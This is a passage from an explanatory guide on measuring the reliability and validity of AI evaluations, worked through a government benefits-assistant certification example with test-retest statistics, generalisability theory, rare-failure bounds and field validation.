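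Sarkar also switched off caching, which stores an answer and returns it when the same request arrives again. The agency should check that the vendor did the same. Otherwise, a repeated test may only return copies of earlier answers, making the assistant look perfectly consistent even if it isn't.

The benefits assistant has sources of variation besides the model. Its search component may return different passages after an update to the index, and a slow lookup may time out on one run and succeed on the next. Rerunning the bare model would miss both. An evaluator can remove some of this variation. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested agents in nine languages. Some of their source benchmarks used a language model to imitate the tools, and they replaced these imitations with handwritten tools that always respond the same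 way. This made comparisons between languages fairer but the test less realistic.

### What a retest coefficient measures

Psychometricians usually express test-retest reliability as a correlation. They give a group of people the same test on two occasions and correlate the two sets of scores, $X_1$ and $X_2$:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_2)}{\mathrm{SD}(X_1)\,\mathrm{SD}(X_2)}$$

If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated and equally large, $r$ estimates the reliability coefficient. The typical size of the error, in the units of the test, is the standard error of measurement:

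$$\mathrm{SEM} = \mathrm{SD}\sqrt{1 - r}$$

Suppose a regulator tests 30 benefits assistants twice. Their scores have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and the retest coefficient is 0.84, so the SEM is $2\sqrt{0.16} = 0.8$ points. A buyer then shortlists the best of them, whose scores have a standard deviation of only 0.9 points. If the error is still 0.8 points, the test is as precise as before, but the coefficient for the shortlist falls to $1 - 0.8^2/0.9^2 \approx 0.21$.

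The correlation cannot be calculated for a single assistant, because it depends on differences between systems. It is also unaffected by any change that shifts every system's score by the same amount. If a bug in the scoring program lowered all 30 assistants' scores by three points on the second occasion, $r$ would still be 0.84.

Psychometricians rely on correlations partly because people remember questions and get tired, which limits how often they can repeat a test. A system that keeps no memory between sessions can take the same test fifty times, so evaluators can measure the spread of its scores directly. If the vendor runs the 400 questions five times and gets 386, 383, 388, 384 and 385 acceptable answers, the standard deviation is 1.9 answers, or about 0.5 percentage points. This is the SEM of one run on these questions.

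Rerunning the same tasks measures how steady a system is, but it can badly understate how uncertain the system's score is. Agent A from the earlier example would get the same score on every run, so its SEM would be zero. Yet a set of 400 tasks might contain only 30 of the kind it fails instead of the expected 40. Agent A would then score 92.5% every time, although its true rate is 90%. About one in twenty task sets would be at least that favorable, and no number of reruns would reveal it. Agent B's score would vary by about 1.5 points between runs on the same tasks. If each run used a fresh set of tasks, both agents' scores would vary by that amount.

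### How often the verdict would change

For a certificate, the score matters mainly because it falls on one side of the pass mark or the other. Decision consistency is the share of test-takers who get the same verdict from two equivalent tests. For one system, it is the probability that two such tests agree. If the system passes with probability $\pi$, that is

$$\pi^2 + (1-\pi)^2$$

The exact binomial distribution gives $\pi$ for a test of 400 fresh questions with a pass mark of 95%, so that 380 acceptable answers are enough:

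| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing | Chance that two tests agree |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 1% | 97% |
| 94% | 23% | 64% |
| 95% | 56% | 51% |
| 96% | 87% | 78% |
| 97% | 99% | 98% |

An assistant with a true rate of 96% meets the agency's requirement and still fails the test about 13% of the time. One at 94% doesn't meet it and passes about 23% of the time. At exactly 95%, a second test is about as likely to contradict the first as to confirm it. These figures assume perfect grading and questions drawn independently, so a real test would do somewhat worse. (Splitting the error among questions, graders and runs shows where more effort would help most.)

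The table also shows why the agency should ask how many times the vendor ran the test. A vendor whose assistant is really at 94% could take three such tests and report only the best. The chance of at least one pass is $1 - 0.765^3$, or about 55%. The agency can instead require a pass on two separate sets of questions. That cuts the chance of accepting the 94% assistant from 23% to under 6%, but raises the chance of rejecting the 96% one from 13% to 24%. The agency might still choose to require both passes, since it considers a false pass worse than a false rejection.

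Choosing the best of several bidders can be just as unstable. Sarkar ranked the eight models by how repeatable their lists were, then reranked them on thousands of random redraws of the prompts. The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of the redraws, but the top two each kept their place in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The model in first place had completed repeated runs on only three prompts. A buyer could have used this ranking to rule out the worst model, but not to pick the best.

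### The same test in another laboratory

In measurement science, repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test with the same people, equipment and procedure over a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when another laboratory does the test with its own people and equipment. A test can have good repeatability but poor reproducibility, for example if a bug in one laboratory's scoring program causes the same error in every run.

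In October and November 2024, three government institutes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which then had another name, each tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the US, UK and Singaporean institutes' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by more than five percentage points, even though all three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

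The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the programs that extracted the final answers and to limits on how much the model could write. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2% after the correction. The US score was 96.4% (±0.5) and the UK score was 94.8% (±0.6).

The error in Singapore's first score was more than ten times the margin that either of the other institutes reported, which was possible because such margins don't account for a faulty procedure. Even with the corrected scores, a pass mark of 95% would have led the US and Singapore to accept the model and the UK to reject it. All three used the same benchmark, so chance in the selection of questions can't explain the remaining gap. The UK institute's use of different worked examples may explain part of it. This was an easy case because school mathematics problems have one right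 answer, whereas a benefits test adds caseworkers' judgement to every other source of disagreement.

Results on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, were even further apart, at 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 on a 100-point scale. The institutes had deliberately written different prompts, so these differences don't show poor reproducibility. The US institute got the highest score after spending extra time refining its instructions. The agency's claim covers the assistant with the instructions the vendor delivered, so a laboratory that improves those instructions before testing is measuring a different product.

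The Network held two more joint exercises, one on safety in several languages and one on agents. They provide less evidence about reproducibility, because the members mostly divided the work instead of duplicating it. In the agent exercise, Singapore ran the main tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and other members graded the results in their own languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found that the lead institutes ran the models in every exercise. However, Australia ran independent tests in both later exercises, and France and Korea ran their own variations in the agent exercise. A certificate that another country is supposed to recognise depends on several countries each running the whole test, not just sharing the grading.

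A second laboratory can repeat a test only if the first kept good records. In its guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep every input and output, the automated grader's own logs, the version of the model, the company that served it, the version of the test code and all the settings. When two laboratories disagree, these records let them go beyond comparing totals to find the first answer on which their results diverge and work out why.

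### Whether the tested system is still in service

An assistant can change while its name stays the same. The model usually runs on a provider's servers, and according to the Network's guidance, different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A provider may store the model's numbers at lower precision to save money, or reduce the amount of text it can take in. A bug in the serving software can have similar effects. The release number in the agency's claim may not reflect any of these changes.

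In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for longer inputs. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Users complained before Anthropic had found the causes, and the company later acknowledged that its evaluations had missed the problem. A fault that affects only some requests is hard to catch with a small test. If the benefits assistant's failure rate rose from 4% to 20% on 16% of its requests, its share of acceptable answers would fall by only about 2.6 percentage points.

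Providers also withdraw models. Four of the eight that Sarkar tested were gone within ten weeks, so nobody can run that study again. Another model had returned no usable results, possibly because Sarkar's program stopped waiting too soon, but the provider retired it before Sarkar could check. If the assistant's model is withdrawn, the saved answers may be the only remaining evidence for the certificate, though caseworkers can still regrade them.

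To detect less obvious changes, the agency can keep a private set of questions and ask them again at intervals. Suppose the assistant gets 386 of 400 right in March and 377 in June. A fall of nine could easily be chance if the two sets of questions were different, but with the same questions the agency can check which answers changed. Say 12 went from acceptable to unacceptable and three went the other way. If the assistant's overall accuracy had not changed, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, would occur only about 3.5% of the time. A result this unlikely is good reason to ask the vendor what happened, and the contract can specify whether it also triggers a full retest.

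The comparison only works if the same caseworkers grade both sets without knowing which is which, and if the agency leaves out questions whose right answer changed when a benefit rate went up in April. The agency also needs new questions to show that the assistant still meets the 95% requirement, because every rerun of the private set repeats whatever luck went into choosing its 400 questions.

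## Deciding how many questions, graders and repeats are needed

A test score depends partly on which questions the tester drew, who graded the answers and how each question was worded. Grading costs money, so the agency must choose between more questions, more caseworkers to grade the answers and more repeats. It can work out the best balance in advance using generalisability theory, a branch of psychometrics. A small trial shows how much each source adds to the error, and the agency can then calculate how accurate a larger test would be.

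### The usual interval for 386 out of 400

Evaluators usually report uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The calculation starts from the standard error, the typical size of the error in a score. For a share $p$ of $n$ answers, the usual formula is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.965 \times 0.035}{400}} \approx 0.009$$

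or 0.9 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the score gives 94.7% to 98.3%, but this shortcut works poorly for scores near 100%. Wilson's method, which allows for that, gives 94.2% to 97.9%. The interval includes values on both sides of 95%, so the vendor's result doesn't show that the assistant meets the requirement.

Even this interval is too narrow for the agency's claim. The formula allows for luck in the choice of questions and in the assistant's answers to them, but it takes for granted that any other grader or wording would have given the same score on average. (It also treats the questions as independent, which they aren't if several come from the same user.)

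### Finding where the error comes from

Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out generalisability theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) developed it further. Classical test theory has a single error term, $E$. Generalisability theory splits it into variance components, one for each source of error. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows how to apply the theory to language models as graders. For the agency, the steps would be:

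1. Choose the sources of error. These are the conditions that could change without changing the claim. The claim covers any question that the public asks about the three benefits, and the judgement of any trained caseworker, so questions and graders both count. So does the wording that the test puts around each question, such as a line introducing it as a message from a claimant. The vendor's standing instructions don't count, because they are part of the product.
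2. Run a small crossed pilot, in which the assistant answers every question in every wording and every grader marks every answer. With 60 questions, three wordings and four caseworkers, that makes 720 marks. Crossing keeps the sources apart. If one caseworker rejects more of the same answers than the others do, the reason must be strictness, because they all saw the same answers.
3. Estimate the variance components. Standard statistical software does this by treating each mark (1 for acceptable, 0 for unacceptable) as an overall average plus separate effects for the question, the grader and the wording, plus a residual.
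4. Project the error of other designs. Divide each component by the number of questions, graders or wordings that the design averages over, then add up the results.

Say the pilot gives these components:

| Source | Variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.024 | Some questions get acceptable answers much more often than others |
| Graders | 0.0004 | A caseworker's acceptance rate typically differs from the average by 2 points ($\sqrt{0.0004} = 0.02$) |
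| Wordings | 0.0001 | A wording typically moves the score by 1 point |
| Residual | 0.010 | Everything else, such as changes between runs and disagreements about particular answers |

These values assume that the revised rubric has cut disagreement between two caseworkers from 5% of answers to about 2%. The residual here includes interactions, such as a caseworker being strict only about disability benefits, which a fuller analysis would estimate separately.

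With $n_q$ questions, $n_g$ graders and $n_w$ wordings, all crossed, the error variance of the average score is

$$\sigma^2_\Delta = \frac{0.024}{n_q} + \frac{0.0004}{n_g} + \frac{0.0001}{n_w} + \frac{0.010}{n_q n_g n_w}$$

and its square root is the standard error. For the vendor's test, with 400 questions, one grader and one wording, the four terms are 0.00006, 0.0004, 0.0001 and 0.000025. The standard error is 2.4 points, more than two and a half times the usual figure. Graders account for only about 1% of the variance in a single mark but 68% of the variance in the vendor's score. Averaging over 400 questions evens out easy and hard ones, but it does nothing about a lenient grader who marked all of them.

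### Comparing designs

The same formula gives the error of tests that the agency hasn't run:

| Design | Marks needed | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 questions, usual formula | 400 | 0.9 |
| 400 questions, one grader, one wording | 400 | 2.4 |
| 133 questions, three graders, one wording | 399 | 2.1 |
| 200 questions, three graders, three wordings | 1,800 | 1.7 |
| 400 questions, shared out among three graders and three wordings | 400 | 1.6 |

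With one grader and one wording, even a million questions would leave an error of 2.2 points. Using three graders on a third as many questions takes the same amount of grading and gives a slightly smaller error. In the last design, the assistant answers a third of the questions in each wording, and each caseworker grades a random third of the answers. This reduces the error further because each answer gets only one mark, so the score averages over three levels of strictness without any cut in the number of questions. Only the pilot needs crossing, to separate the sources of error. Single marks can't be used to measure agreement between caseworkers, so the agency should still send some of the answers to two of them.

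An error of 1.6 points is still large when deciding whether the assistant meets a 95% threshold. The assistant would have to score about 97.6% before the agency could be 95% confident that its true score is at least 95%, and with the vendor's design it would have to score about 99%. Reducing the error to one point would take about 1,000 questions divided among eight caseworkers and eight wordings. Training caseworkers to grade more alike can replace some of this increase, because halving the typical difference in strictness, from 2 points to 1, reduces the error from graders as much as employing four times as many of them.

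Repeats help less than people tend to expect. Asking each of the 400 questions three times averages out some of the residual, but asking 1,200 different questions once each would require the same number of marks and reduce both the residual and the larger question component. Repeats make sense when good questions are scarce, or when the agency wants to know how consistent the assistant is.

The projections rely on estimates from the pilot, which are imprecise. With four caseworkers, the 95% interval for the typical difference in strictness runs from about 1.1 to 7.5 points, and with ten it would run from 1.4 to 3.7. About two of the 60 questions would get a bad answer, so the estimates of the other components are rough too. The agency should check whether its choice of design depends on the exact figures. Here it doesn't, because the designs rank in the same order even if the grader component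 is half or double the estimate.

### Fixed and random graders

The calculation so far treats graders as random, meaning that they represent a wider group to which the result should apply. Graders are fixed if they are themselves the standard and nobody wants to generalise beyond them. If the agency treats the vendor's one grader and one wording as fixed, those two terms drop out of the formula and the standard error falls to 0.9 points, the same as the usual figure. The usual formula is therefore correct for the narrower claim of how often this grader would accept the assistant's answers with this wording. The agency's graders are random because its claim is about what "a trained caseworker" would send.

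The same choice applies to automated graders. In Kishore's example, treating the three language-model graders as fixed raises one measure of dependability from 0.90 to 0.96 without any new data. A certificate that uses the higher number has to name those models and limit its claim to how they would grade.

Treating graders as a random sample doesn't make them a good one. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had two people and seven AI models grade 120 essays from a Chinese exam, and treated them as a sample from a larger pool of possible graders. But four of the seven models were versions of ChatGPT, which is a narrow sample of possible AI graders. A buyer who wants a result to hold for other graders should choose models from several developers.

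### The Φ coefficient and pass marks

A regulator that tests many assistants may want one figure for how dependably the test measures them. Generalisability theory offers Φ (phi), the dependability coefficient:

$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_\Delta}$$

Here $\sigma^2_s$ is the variance of the systems' true scores and $\sigma^2_\Delta$ is the error variance from the formula above. If the true scores of the assistants on the market have a standard deviation of 2 points, Φ is 0.41 for the vendor's design and 0.61 for the shared-out design with the same number of marks.

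Φ suits a pass mark because it counts every error that could move a score across the mark. The related generalisability coefficient, $E\rho^2$, excludes errors that shift all the systems equally, so it suits rankings, as does the consistency version of the intraclass correlation. An agency assessing only one product should use the standard error instead of either coefficient.

Kishore uses simulated ratings of learners' written requests to show how misleading repeated runs can be. When one model graded the same text five times with the same instructions, Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.93. But Φ for a single rating was only 0.67 once other models and instructions counted as sources of error. Averaging five runs raised it to 0.71, while averaging one run from each of three models raised it to 0.82. The simulated models were also built to reward long answers more than the human graders did.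 This bias was not visible in any of the reliability or agreement figures, and appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each answer, which the agency could also do.

### How real tests divide the error

The agency's components are invented, but a real safety test has shown a similar pattern. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calls the combined error from every stage of an evaluation "total evaluation error". For AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, three language models graded 141 answers from four AI systems. Most answers were clearly safe, and the graders disagreed about the borderline ones. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular answers accounted for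 another 16.7%. The wording of the grading instructions accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, but another 12.4% came from wordings that affected some graders more than others.

Three graders are too few to estimate the percentages precisely, but the total share related to graders was 73%, and it stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing dropped any one grader. On this benchmark and a task about political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so an ordinary report would have understated the error by a factor of about two to three.

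Messing then projected the cost and error of 360 designs for the safety test. Compared with one grader and one wording, using three of each lowered the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats lowered it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Replacing some questions with more graders lowered the standard error by 9% at no extra cost. Messing's formula assumes that every grader marks every answer, so dividing the answers among graders might do better.

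Multiple-choice tests differ in that they have an answer key and need no grader. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, Messing found that about 80% of the variance came from the questions and under 3% from the wording. The best plan was to spend the budget on new questions until the pool of 200 ran out, and then on different wordings. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large with the same budget. Messing excluded one wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because many replies were cut short. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance from wording to 70%. In a pilot, a fault in the test may therefore look like sensitivity to wording, so someone should read the answers before calculating anything.

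Collecting more data with the same grader can make an interval less trustworthy. In simulations based on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI answers, Messing replaced the voters with a single automated grader. The target was the average over three graders and five wordings. With 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% interval contained that target only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around the single grader's own average.

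A grader may also favour one product's style over another's, and more questions can't fix that either. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the effect with 350,000 judgements by up to nine automated graders on four sets of open-ended questions. As the number of questions grows, the generalisability coefficient for a single grader approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sg}}$$

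where $\sigma^2_{sg}$ is the variance from graders favouring particular systems. With six current models as graders, this limit ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, so one grader was nearly good enough on one set, and good enough on the other three, by the common standard of 0.8. When Anand added three further graders, including a deliberately weak one, no set reached 0.8. These figures concern ranking, and a pass mark also has to allow for strictness.

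Anand found that, on one benchmark, replacing a general rubric with the benchmark's own instructions, scale and reference answers cut the number of graders needed from 18 to 3. Giving an automated grader the correct benefit rule for each question might therefore help more than adding several graders. Anand also found that 99.8% of the repeated gradings were at first stored copies of earlier responses, so the agency should switch off caching for an automated grader as well as for the assistant.

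### One question set or all similar questions

Questions can also be treated as fixed or random. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST AI 800-3, 2026) distinguish a system's benchmark accuracy, which is its performance on one fixed set of questions, from its generalised accuracy, which is its performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. They tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that generalised accuracy needs a wider interval, because it allows for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy (NIST, *New Report*).

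The agency needs generalised accuracy for the certificate, and benchmark accuracy for the private question set that it reruns to detect changes. The usual standard error of 0.9 points suits generalised accuracy with one grader and one wording, but it is too large for comparing results on the same questions.

Keller and colleagues also fit statistical models that estimate how difficult each question is. These usually give narrower intervals but require more assumptions about the data. Evaluators can also use them to judge whether a test needs more questions or more repeats. On two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies, the AI models averaged about 83%. Their results varied more from question to question on the tables, where extra questions would help most, and more from run to run on the fallacies, where repeats would be more useful. The difficulty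 estimates can also expose poor labels. On a benchmark of hard science questions, the difficulty that the question writers had assigned was only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI models.

### Failures too rare to show up in a test

Telling a claimant that they don't need to report a new job could cost them thousands, so the agency wants such errors to be far rarer than 5%. If serious errors occur at a rate $r$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

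$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A test of 400 answers with no serious error therefore allows a rate of up to about 0.75%. With 20,000 questions a month, that could mean 150 serious errors every month. Ruling out lower rates takes many more trials:

| Rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Equivalent public use | Grading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Half a day | 10 hours |
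| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 days | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 weeks | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15 months | 10,000 hours |

These numbers assume that the graders notice every serious error. If they miss half and find none in 400 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. A plan that tolerates one serious error needs more trials, about 474,000 for the last row. The trials also have to resemble real use, because results on 300,000 easy questions are little evidence of how the system handles hard ones.

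### What aviation and driving have learned

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

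Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that handle inputs rarely but can process each one quickly. At one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing would take only 1.3 years. A benefits assistant is closer to this case than a flight computer, because a vendor can run thousands of copies at once. But they point out that someone must also check whether each answer is correct. For the agency, grading 300,000 answers would be much more work than generating them.

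Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem in terms of what to expect next. If a system has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 400 trials without a serious error, there is an even chance of at least one in the next 400, and about a 98% chance of at least one in the next month's 20,000 questions.

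Real buyers know other things, such as the vendor's record, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a good record adds less confidence than people might hope. If ten earlier products from the same process had all met the requirement, and nothing else was known, the chance that the next one would meet it is 11 in 12. The remaining 1 in 12 chance is a lot of doubt when the requirement is no more than one error in 100,000 answers.

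Finding and fixing errors doesn't avoid the problem, because testers tend to find the common errors first. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Each further gain in reliability took proportionally longer. Any repair may also introduce a new fault, so if the vendor fixes a serious error after 200,000 trials, the agency can't simply count those trials towards the new release.

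In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever set one numerical limit for all software. What a test can show depends on the system and on how much testing the buyer can afford. They accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but say that the main doubt is then whether the test software and its marking are right. The same doubt applies to an automated grader, which could mark 300,000 answers in a day and miss the same kind of error every time.

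Self-driving cars are a useful test of the argument because companies have now driven distances that once looked impossible. In 2016, when Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how many miles of driving it would take to show that driverless cars were safe. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing a rate no higher than that would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles.

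Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, reported over 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026. By the end of June, it had passed 270 million, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. This is strong evidence about injuries, which are common enough to count over that distance. The evidence about deaths is weaker because, at the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three in 270 million miles, so one more or fewer would change the comparison considerably. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped.

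The miles accumulated faster than Kalra and Paddock's 100-car fleet could have driven them, but most came from cars already carrying the public, so the evidence was not available when regulators first had to decide. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion among safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car except its mileage. The contributor argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. That seems right, but the contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove this way because the result depends so much on the initial confidence.

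### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A test that records only whether an answer was bad throws away some information. An assistant might give a safe answer to a question this time but a dangerous one on one attempt in 500. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near misses to forecast failures that haven't appeared yet. For each test question, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model behaves badly, either by asking many times or by reading the probability of a particular output from the model. They convert it to a score,

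$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which increases with the danger, and take the ten highest scores. Among the most dangerous questions, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Extending the line gives the danger of the worst question to expect among 10,000 or 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tried this mostly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, but also on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. When they used 900 requests for dangerous instructions to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of how often a request would have a high chance of succeeding were typically wrong by a factor of about six. For the agency, that could be the difference between two serious errors a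 year and twelve. A simpler method, fitting a curve to all the scores, did much worse, mostly because it underestimated the risk.

The method assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the questions the system receives in use. This can stop being true, because claimants may start asking about a new benefit and attackers will change their approach when one fails. The method also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data, which Jones and colleagues checked only for deployments up to about a thousand times as large as the test. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a different sample of questions can give a noticeably different forecast.

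A benefits assistant can also fail without near misses. If the search index is missing one rule for widowed carers, the assistant may get every question about that rule wrong and show no sign of trouble on the rest. A forecast from housing questions would not detect the gap, however many times the agency asked them. A caseworker who knows which rules are unusual and writes a question for each may find such failures in an afternoon, when random sampling would miss them for months.

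## Checking whether test results predict performance in use

Adding questions and graders gives the agency a more precise measure of how the assistant performs on the test, but does not show whether claimants get acceptable answers on the website. Inferring that from the test result is the extrapolation step in Kane's chain of inferences, and the vendor has offered no evidence for it. The most direct evidence comes from checking criterion validity, which is how well a test result agrees with an outcome measured in real use. An employer can check the criterion validity of an entrance test by comparing applicants' scores with how well they do the job a year later.

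### Choosing an outcome

The outcome should be something the buyer would care about even if there were no test. For the benefits assistant, caseworkers could judge the answers that real claimants got. The agency could also check whether those claimants sent the right form or, months later, received the right payment. The payment matters most, but it also depends on many things other than the assistant. A claimant may ignore a wrong answer because a neighbour knew better, or fill in the form badly after reading a correct one.

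The agency's claim is about acceptable answers, so the first step is to compare the test results with whether caseworkers accept the answers in use. Following a few hundred claimants through to payment would then show whether the accepted answers help claimants.

Measuring the outcome requires a field test. The same caseworkers should grade the test answers and the real ones, shuffled together, so that differences in grading strictness aren't mistaken for differences between the test and real use. The caseworkers will often guess correctly which answers are which, because real questions are messier, but they will at least apply the same standard to both.

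### Allowing for noise in both measures

When a regulator has test scores and field results for a group of systems, the usual summary is the correlation between them. Errors in either measure lower it, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much. Suppose the errors in the test score $X$ and the field measure $Y$ are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. They then widen the spread of each measure without changing the covariance. If $r_{XX}$ and $r_{YY}$ are the two reliabilities, the true scores have standard deviations of $\mathrm{SD}(X)\sqrt{r_{XX}}$ and $\mathrm{SD}(Y)\sqrt{r_{YY}}$, so the correlation between them is

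$$\rho = \frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{r_{XX}\,r_{YY}}}$$

Psychometricians call this the correction for attenuation. With a test reliability of 0.7, a field reliability of 0.6 and an observed correlation of 0.4, it gives

$$\rho = \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.6}} \approx 0.62$$

The correction helps a researcher tell whether a correlation is weak because the test measures the wrong thing or only because both measures are noisy. But 0.62 is the correlation for an error-free test, which no buyer has. A regulator who has to rely on the actual test should correct only for noise in the field measure, which gives $0.4/\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.52$.

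The correction also magnifies uncertainty. With 30 systems, the 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.4 runs from about 0.05 to 0.66. Correcting both ends gives a range from 0.07 to slightly above 1, the maximum possible correlation. If the same automated grader marks both the test and the field answers, the errors in the two sets of scores become related. A grader biased towards one product's style will favour that product both times, which raises the observed correlation, and the correction then raises it further.

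### The gap at the pass mark

Even a correlation close to 1 doesn't tell a certifier whether a system meets its requirement. Say a regulator has results for five assistants:

| Assistant | Acceptable in the test | Acceptable in use | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 96% | 2 |
| B | 97% | 94% | 3 |
| C | 96% | 93% | 3 |
| D | 95% | 89% | 6 |
| E | 94% | 88% | 6 |

The correlation is 0.98. With a pass mark of 95%, four of the five assistants pass the test, but three of these are false passes because only A meets a 95% requirement in use. The correlation is high because assistants that do better on the test also do better in use. Like a retest correlation, it is unaffected by any shift that changes every system's score equally. A certifier needs to know the gap between test and use for the system in question, at scores near the pass mark.

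The other five assistants' results help a little. A straight line fitted to them predicts about 93% in use for a new assistant that scores 96.5% on the test, as the vendor's did. But the 95% prediction interval runs from about 90% to 96%, and it holds only if the new assistant resembles the other five. To learn the gap between its own assistant's test score and its performance in use, the agency has to measure that assistant in use.

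### Lesson ratings and pupils' learning

Few studies combine a test, an expert judgement and a final outcome, because final outcomes are slow and expensive to collect. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, did so with data from schools. They had 16 language models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, such as how the teacher managed behaviour or dealt with pupils' mistakes. The lessons came from a study of about 350 fourth- and fifth-grade teachers in four US school districts. Trained observers had already rated the same lessons from video. The data also included value-added scores, which estimate how much more a teacher's pupils learned in a year than their earlier results and circumstances would predict.

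For each pair of lessons, Hardy and Kim checked whether a model ranked the two in the same order as the observers did, and in the same order as the learning gains. If there are no ties, their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so a τ of 0.2 would mean that 60% of pairs agree.

Models whose ratings agreed more closely with the observers' ratings did not match pupils' learning gains any better, and in many cases they matched them less well. Models often gave higher marks to teachers whose pupils gained less. The models also agreed with one another more than with the observers.

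Combining models didn't help. Hardy and Kim tried giving more weight to models that did well on a benchmark of teaching knowledge, and separately tried counting only the lessons that three models rated the same. Both methods often made the ratings agree less with learning. The choice of model or prompt accounted for only about 15% of the variation in error. Much of the rest depended on the specific combination of model and transcript, so a school district would probably gain little by looking for a better model.

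The outcome measure is very noisy. A value-added score covers a teacher's whole year, while the models read part of one lesson and couldn't see the classroom. This noise pulls τ towards zero, so weak agreement with learning is not very surprising. The 16 negative results are harder to dismiss, but they are not independent evidence. All the models rated the same lessons and tended to agree, so an unlucky sample of lessons would have pushed all their results the same way. The study does support the claim that close agreement with experts doesn't guarantee close agreement with the outcome. An automated grader could therefore match the agency's caseworkers well and still pass answers that leave claimants with the wrong payment.

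### Code that passes its tests

Programming offers a cleaner comparison, because software projects already have maintainers who decide which changes to accept. SWE-bench Verified, for a long time a leading benchmark for AI programmers, has 500 reported problems from 12 projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a program grades each attempt by checking that the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and that the tests that passed before still do. Maintainers also want code that other people can read and that follows the project's conventions.

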